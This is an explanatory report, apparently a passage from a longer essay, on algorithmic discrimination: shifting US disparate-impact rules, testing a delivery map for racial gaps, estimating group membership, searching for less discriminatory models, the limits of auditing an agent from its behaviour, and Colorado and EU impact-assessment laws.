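In housing, less has changed so far. HUD proposed on January 14 to remove its disparate-impact regulation and leave the subject to the courts. In August, it reopened comments for 60 days and proposed removing similar provisions from its rules for recipients of federal money. It seems not to have issued a final rule by early December. Even if it does, people can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognized them and an agency can't overrule the Court. The Act also covers home financing, so a mortgage applicant can still bring a federal claim that the CFPB denies to someone seeking a personal loan, the kind of loan in the audit by Coots and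 colleagues.

Other agencies have taken similar steps. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department rescinded its regulation in June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did the same in July. On employment, The New York Sun's *Unintentional Discrimination Is an Oxymoron* (2026) quotes the Justice Department as calling disparate-impact liability unconstitutional "as currently interpreted by EEOC."

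Many states disagree. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, published joint guidance stating that protections against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* adds that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute. A national lender that stopped checking for unintended gaps between groups after the CFPB's rule could still be liable under the laws of several large states.

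### Delivery, retail prices and other gaps in the law

Even before these changes, the federal statutes might not have covered Amazon's map. Same-day delivery of household goods is not housing, credit or employment, and Amazon did not run Prime as a federally funded program. The part of the Civil Rights Act that covers businesses open to the public lists hotels, restaurants and theaters but not shops in general. An 1866 law guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts and applies to shops, but it prohibits only intentional discrimination. For the same reasons, these laws probably don't prohibit the unequal effect of the Princeton Review's prices.

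The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices in most industries, but in August 2026 it ruled out treating an unjustified racial gap in prices or delivery as unfair. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that cases based on such gaps exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

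State law may cover more, depending on how each state defines a business open to the public and whether its law covers unequal effects as well as intentional discrimination. The joint guidance mentions jobs, homes, loans, schools and health care, but it does not mention parcel delivery.

In the European Union, residents of a mostly Roma district without same-day delivery would have a much clearer legal basis for suing, because the Racial Equality Directive covers all services available to the public. A separate directive does the same for sex. The EU directive on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation applies only to employment, so if the district's residents were mostly pensioners, they would have to rely on national law.

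## How far the harm can be foreseen

Amazon could have found the gap in its delivery map before launch, but other gaps are harder to foresee. Some are visible only in a company's private records, and some arise only once a system competes with other systems or changes the behavior of the people it serves.

### Before anyone builds the system

Before it builds a model, a firm can ask who had the chance to produce the records behind each input. Subscriptions, past orders and credit files come from people who already had access to services or credit, so people whom companies once turned away will be missing from these records or look like poor prospects.

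To check the target a system is trained to predict, a firm can ask whether past exclusion could have made that target differ from what the firm wants to know. Anyone who knew that American patients differ in their access to care had reason to doubt a health score that predicted cost, but they would have needed medical records to learn how large the error was.

Companies often skip this stage. In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) describe most industry efforts as informal, based on checklists or team discussions, with fairness often an afterthought. They favor explicit, written fairness requirements that someone can verify.

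In the ten-district city, a rule could forbid any map that covers less than 35 percent of either racial group if another map covers at least 35 percent of both and loses less than 1 percent of orders. The order-maximizing map fails because it covers 14.7 percent of Black residents. The map that replaces the fifth district with the sixth passes.

### A trial run on past data

Before launch, the firm can run the finished optimizer on last year's data, record whom it would have served, and compare the groups. It can then vary the assumptions it is least sure of, such as how many districts it will have the capacity to serve in the ten-district city.

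| Districts served | Black residents covered | White residents covered | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.7% | 68.2% | 53 |
| 6 | 41.2% | 69.7% | 29 |
| 7 | 44.1% | 83.3% | 39 |
| 8 | 47.1% | 97.0% | 50 |
| 9 | 73.5% | 98.5% | 25 |

A firm that expected growth to close the gap would be right at first but wrong a year or two later, because the seventh and eighth districts are mostly white. The firm could work this out in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

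A trial run is good at detecting gaps that come from correlated inputs or unequal costs. It reveals a mismeasured target only if the firm has a second measure to compare it with, as the hospital did with its records of illness. It is weakest at detecting feedback, because past data shows only what happened under past decisions.

### Estimating who belongs to which group

A trial run also needs to know who is in which group, and many companies have no record of it. The usual American substitute for data on race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described in 2009. It combines a surname with an address:

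P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) · P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." The method assumes that within each group, surname and address are unrelated.

Suppose 30 percent of the people with a certain surname in the ten-district city are Black. The sixth district is home to 900 of the city's 3,400 Black residents and 100 of its 6,600 white residents. The formula puts the chance that someone with that surname is Black at 88 percent in the sixth district and 8 percent in the first.

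These estimates can overstate or understate a gap. The table compares two cases, using only addresses to keep the arithmetic simple. In the first, the firm launches the order-maximizing map. In the second, a lender approves every white applicant and half of the Black applicants, wherever they live. The lender's applicants are spread across the city in the same way as its residents.

| Case | True gap | Gap if each person counts as a member of the likelier group | Gap if each person is split between groups by probability |
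|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery map | 53 | 71 | 53 |
| Lender | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Assigning each person to their more likely racial group overstates the gap in delivery, because it counts Black residents of mostly white districts as white and so treats every Black resident as unserved. The same method understates the lender's discrimination, because it groups refused Black applicants with approved white ones. Splitting people between groups by probability measures the delivery gap exactly but understates the lender's discrimination even more.

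A firm that decides by place does not need to guess anyone's race, because the census figures on each area's racial makeup are enough. A firm that decides person by person gets a much less reliable answer, and the loan audit by Coots and colleagues had the same weakness.

### The risks of collecting group data

A company could instead ask people their race. Critics object that a file listing customers' race can leak, that a government could demand it, and that the company could use it to discriminate on purpose. The law reflects some of these fears. American rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race or sex in applications for personal loans, although many mortgage lenders must collect both. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans most processing of data on ethnic origin, but the EU's AI Act makes a narrow exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems.

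The objection is weak when a firm is checking a delivery map, because the firm needs only published totals. It is stronger for loans and job applications, where the alternative is an estimate that may miss half of the gap. A company can reduce the danger by having an outside auditor hold the data, keep it away from the people who make decisions, and delete it after the test. It can also add random noise to group totals, as Meta has done. Noise of about 10 people is 1% of a group of 1,000 but 20% of a group of 50, so this protection reduces accuracy most for the smallest groups.

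A lender that chooses not to record its borrowers' sex can't easily tell whether it overcharges women.

### Searching for a fairer alternative

If the trial run shows a gap, the firm can search for a less discriminatory alternative, which plaintiffs may otherwise propose in court. In the ten-district city, it can list all 252 maps. Seven come within 5 percent of the highest number of orders. Five of those include the sixth district and have a gap of 18 points, while the other two have a gap of 53 points.

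Companies may be able to choose between predictive models that are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose two models each correctly predict whether 800 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay, but the first wrongly refuses 120 women and the second only 60. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2022) call this *Model Multiplicity*. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies covered by civil rights law should have a duty to make a reasonable search for models like the second.

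A basic search trains many models with different random starting points, inputs or settings, discards those that perform too poorly, and compares the gaps of the rest. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replace this trial and error with an optimization problem:

minimize gap(h) subject to error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

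Here h₀ is the lender's current model, h is a candidate replacement, and ε is the extra error the lender will accept. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, the method either finds a better candidate or proves that none exists. The proof is useful to a lender that has searched honestly and found nothing, but it holds only for linear models, the chosen measure of the gap, and the data at hand.

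*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) points out that models are much harder to compare before seeing how they perform on new people. Once the outcomes are known, someone can nearly always fit a rule to them that would have had a smaller gap between groups without performing worse.

The more models a developer compares, the more the smallest measured gap between groups can understate the true one. Suppose a lender tests 20 models on 200 people from each of two groups. Every model approves about half of the applicants and has a true gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the smallest of the 20 will average about 1 point. A lender that chose that model would think it had almost eliminated the gap, though the true gap would still be 10 points.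 With 2,000 people from each group, the smallest measured gap would average about 7 points. The effect is weaker in practice because real candidate models share test data and resemble one another, and the lender can detect it by testing the chosen model on new data.

Laufer and colleagues also find mathematical and computational limits on the search, but consider them weak. They conclude that a legal definition of an adequate alternative cannot be purely numerical and has to include a judgment of what is reasonable.

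### Learning from what happens after launch

Checks before release miss some side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea, a problem that emerged only after companies sold such machines in Asia. In their survey, they attribute such surprises to models that leave out details of the real world, places that differ from the test environment, and users whose preferences nobody recorded.

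In one remedy the survey describes, an agent learns about its side effects from people's feedback. The agent first works out the best result it can achieve on its main task. The designer sets a slack, which is how much of that result the agent may give up. Within that limit, the agent chooses the plan with the fewest reported side effects. With a slack of 1 percent, the software in the ten-district city could lose up to 11 orders. Only one other map is within that limit, and it replaces the fifth district with the sixth. If the software had learned that excluding the sixth district causes harm, it would make the swap.

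It is doubtful that the software would learn this. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback is expensive to collect and can be biased or late. In this city, the bias would probably favor keeping the current map. People complain to companies they already deal with, so a lack of subscribers in the sixth district would lower both its forecast and its number of complaints. People and agents may also describe the world differently. A resident might complain about having no way to get groceries home, while the software represents the district only as a number of orders.

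The survey leaves recommender systems and decision-support systems to future research, but mentions that a system may amplify bias when its objective is wrong or incomplete. It suggests treating this as a serious side effect that requires redesigning the entire model. The health score may need that redesign, but a delivery map with a near-tie needs only one entry changed.

Outside audits, such as the paired ad tests on Facebook, avoid the bias in complaints because the auditor chooses whom to examine. But these auditors can test only what the company exposes.

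### What an agent's behavior can reveal

Anyone with a new city's forecasts can work out in advance what map the planning software will produce. A firm that gives the job to a language-model agent may have only a record of the agent's past choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much one can learn from such a record.

The assumptions favor the observer. The agent acts on an internal model of cause and effect and always chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff, Y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer sees the payoffs, and the agent's model is correct about what each decision leads to in the setting where the observer watched the agent. Even so, many different internal models would produce the same record.

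Both kinds of unfairness considered here are defined by what the agent believes. If the agent approves loans, for example, z₀ is the applicant's group, z₁ is another group, and c is the rest of the application.

- **Direct discrimination** is the difference that group membership alone makes to the payoff the agent expects from a decision, with everything in c held fixed. It asks whether the agent expects a different payoff from a man and a woman with identical applications.
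- **Counterfactual unfairness** starts from a particular applicant and asks what payoff the agent would expect if that person had belonged to the other group. Other facts may then change too. Had this woman been a man, her pay and credit history might have been different.

An observer can learn almost nothing from an agent's behavior about how counterfactually unfair the agent believes its decision to be, because nobody ever sees the same applicant as a member of both groups. If approving women with a certain record brings an average payoff of 0.7, the counterfactual gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that the agent believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is nearly fair.

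The possible range of direct discrimination does shrink as the observer gathers data. Without any data it is 2 wide, from −1 to 1, and a complete record reduces it to

2 − P(c)

where P(c) is the share of all cases with that application. For a kind of application that makes up 10 percent of cases, the range is still 1.9 wide. Suppose instead that c covers 80 percent of cases, half from each group, and that the average payoff is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. The gap then lies between −0.28 and 0.92. It follows from the formulas that zero is always within the range here as well. A record of behavior can therefore rule out extreme direct discrimination in common situations, but it cannot prove that an agent discriminates directly.

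These limits apply to the agent's beliefs in the setting where the observer watched it. They don't stop anyone from counting how many women and men it approved. A tester who controls the inputs can learn more than a passive observer, for example by swapping names, as in AgentFairBench.

An agent's decisions are harder to predict after it moves to a new setting. In one of the paper's examples, a medical agent learns from patients, 40 percent of whom have high blood pressure, and then moves to a population where 90 percent do. An observer cannot tell from its record which of two treatments it will prefer there. If the agent learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know what, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Records from several settings narrow the possibilities.

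The links between group membership and other factors vary from place to place. They contribute to counterfactual unfairness but not to direct discrimination, which is measured with all other factors held fixed. An agent that treats identical applications alike in a mixed city could therefore produce a large gap in a segregated one, much as the same delivery criteria could give different results in Los Angeles and Atlanta. A firm can learn more by testing the agent on the new city's data than by studying its record in the old one.

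### What companies could have known, and when

The documented cases differ in what it took to see the gap.

| Case | Information needed | Earliest possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's 2016 delivery map | The company's ZIP code list and public census data | Before launch |
| Princeton Review prices | The company's price list and public census data | Before launch |
| Health score that predicted cost | Medical records held by hospitals | Before sale, with a hospital's help |
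| Overpricing of loans to women | Repayment records and an estimate of each borrower's sex | After enough borrowers had repaid or defaulted |
| Facebook's response to an ad's picture | The platform's own predictions | Before the ad ran, but only for Facebook |
| Higher prices for reaching women on Facebook | Rival advertisers' bids | While the ad ran |

Companies have the least excuse in the first two cases, where they needed only their own plans and free data to foresee the harm. The maker of the score in the third case also has little excuse, because its customers held the evidence.

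An employer who advertises on Facebook cannot see the rival bids, which change constantly, and a careful review of its own ad would not reveal them. It could still run a small test before spending its full budget. Facebook could have foreseen more, because it had its own predictions and the history of its auctions.

Feedback effects are the hardest to foresee. Simulations can show that a feedback loop is possible, but in the Baltimore simulations even the loop's direction varied. A firm that can't predict such an effect can at least schedule a second check after a year and, for comparison, serve a few places that its forecasts would exclude.

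### Impact assessments in Colorado and the European Union

Lawmakers have tried to make companies foresee some of these harms. Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to use reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination," according to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A company would show such care partly through an impact assessment, a written study of what a system might do to people. HR Dive reported that companies had to complete one every year and within 90 days of any modification. They also had to review each system annually for discrimination and keep the assessments for at least three years, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*.

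Businesses objected to the burden of Colorado's AI law, and the AI company xAI sued in April 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the law was due to take effect on June 30, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

By then, Colorado had decided to replace the law. The governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires no impact assessment. Companies must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review,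 which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable."

This approach helps individuals who know they lost something, but it is poorly suited to finding a gap between groups because each person learns only about their own case. A woman who paid too much for her risk on the lending platform got her loan at almost the same rate as a man, so she would probably never receive an explanation of an adverse decision. Her data would contain nothing to correct.

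Colorado's new law covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but not advertising, search or product recommendations. It also exempts spreadsheets that people analyze by hand without machine learning, although a few columns in a spreadsheet are enough to draw a segregated map. The law divides fault between the company that built a system and the one that used it. People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws.

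The state's attorney general published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year to comply. The attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. EPIC, a privacy organization, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

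Since 2018, the European Union's GDPR has required companies to assess risks to people's rights before they use personal data in certain high-risk ways, such as extensive automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions. Discrimination is among the risks a company should consider, but the regulation doesn't specifically require it to compare outcomes by group.

The AI Act adds a "fundamental rights impact assessment," which must identify the groups a system is likely to affect and the harms they may suffer. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The original start date was August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. A lender might discover through such an assessment that it overcharges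 women. A retailer planning delivery routes would have no such duty, because neither the EU nor Colorado lists parcel delivery as a high-risk use.
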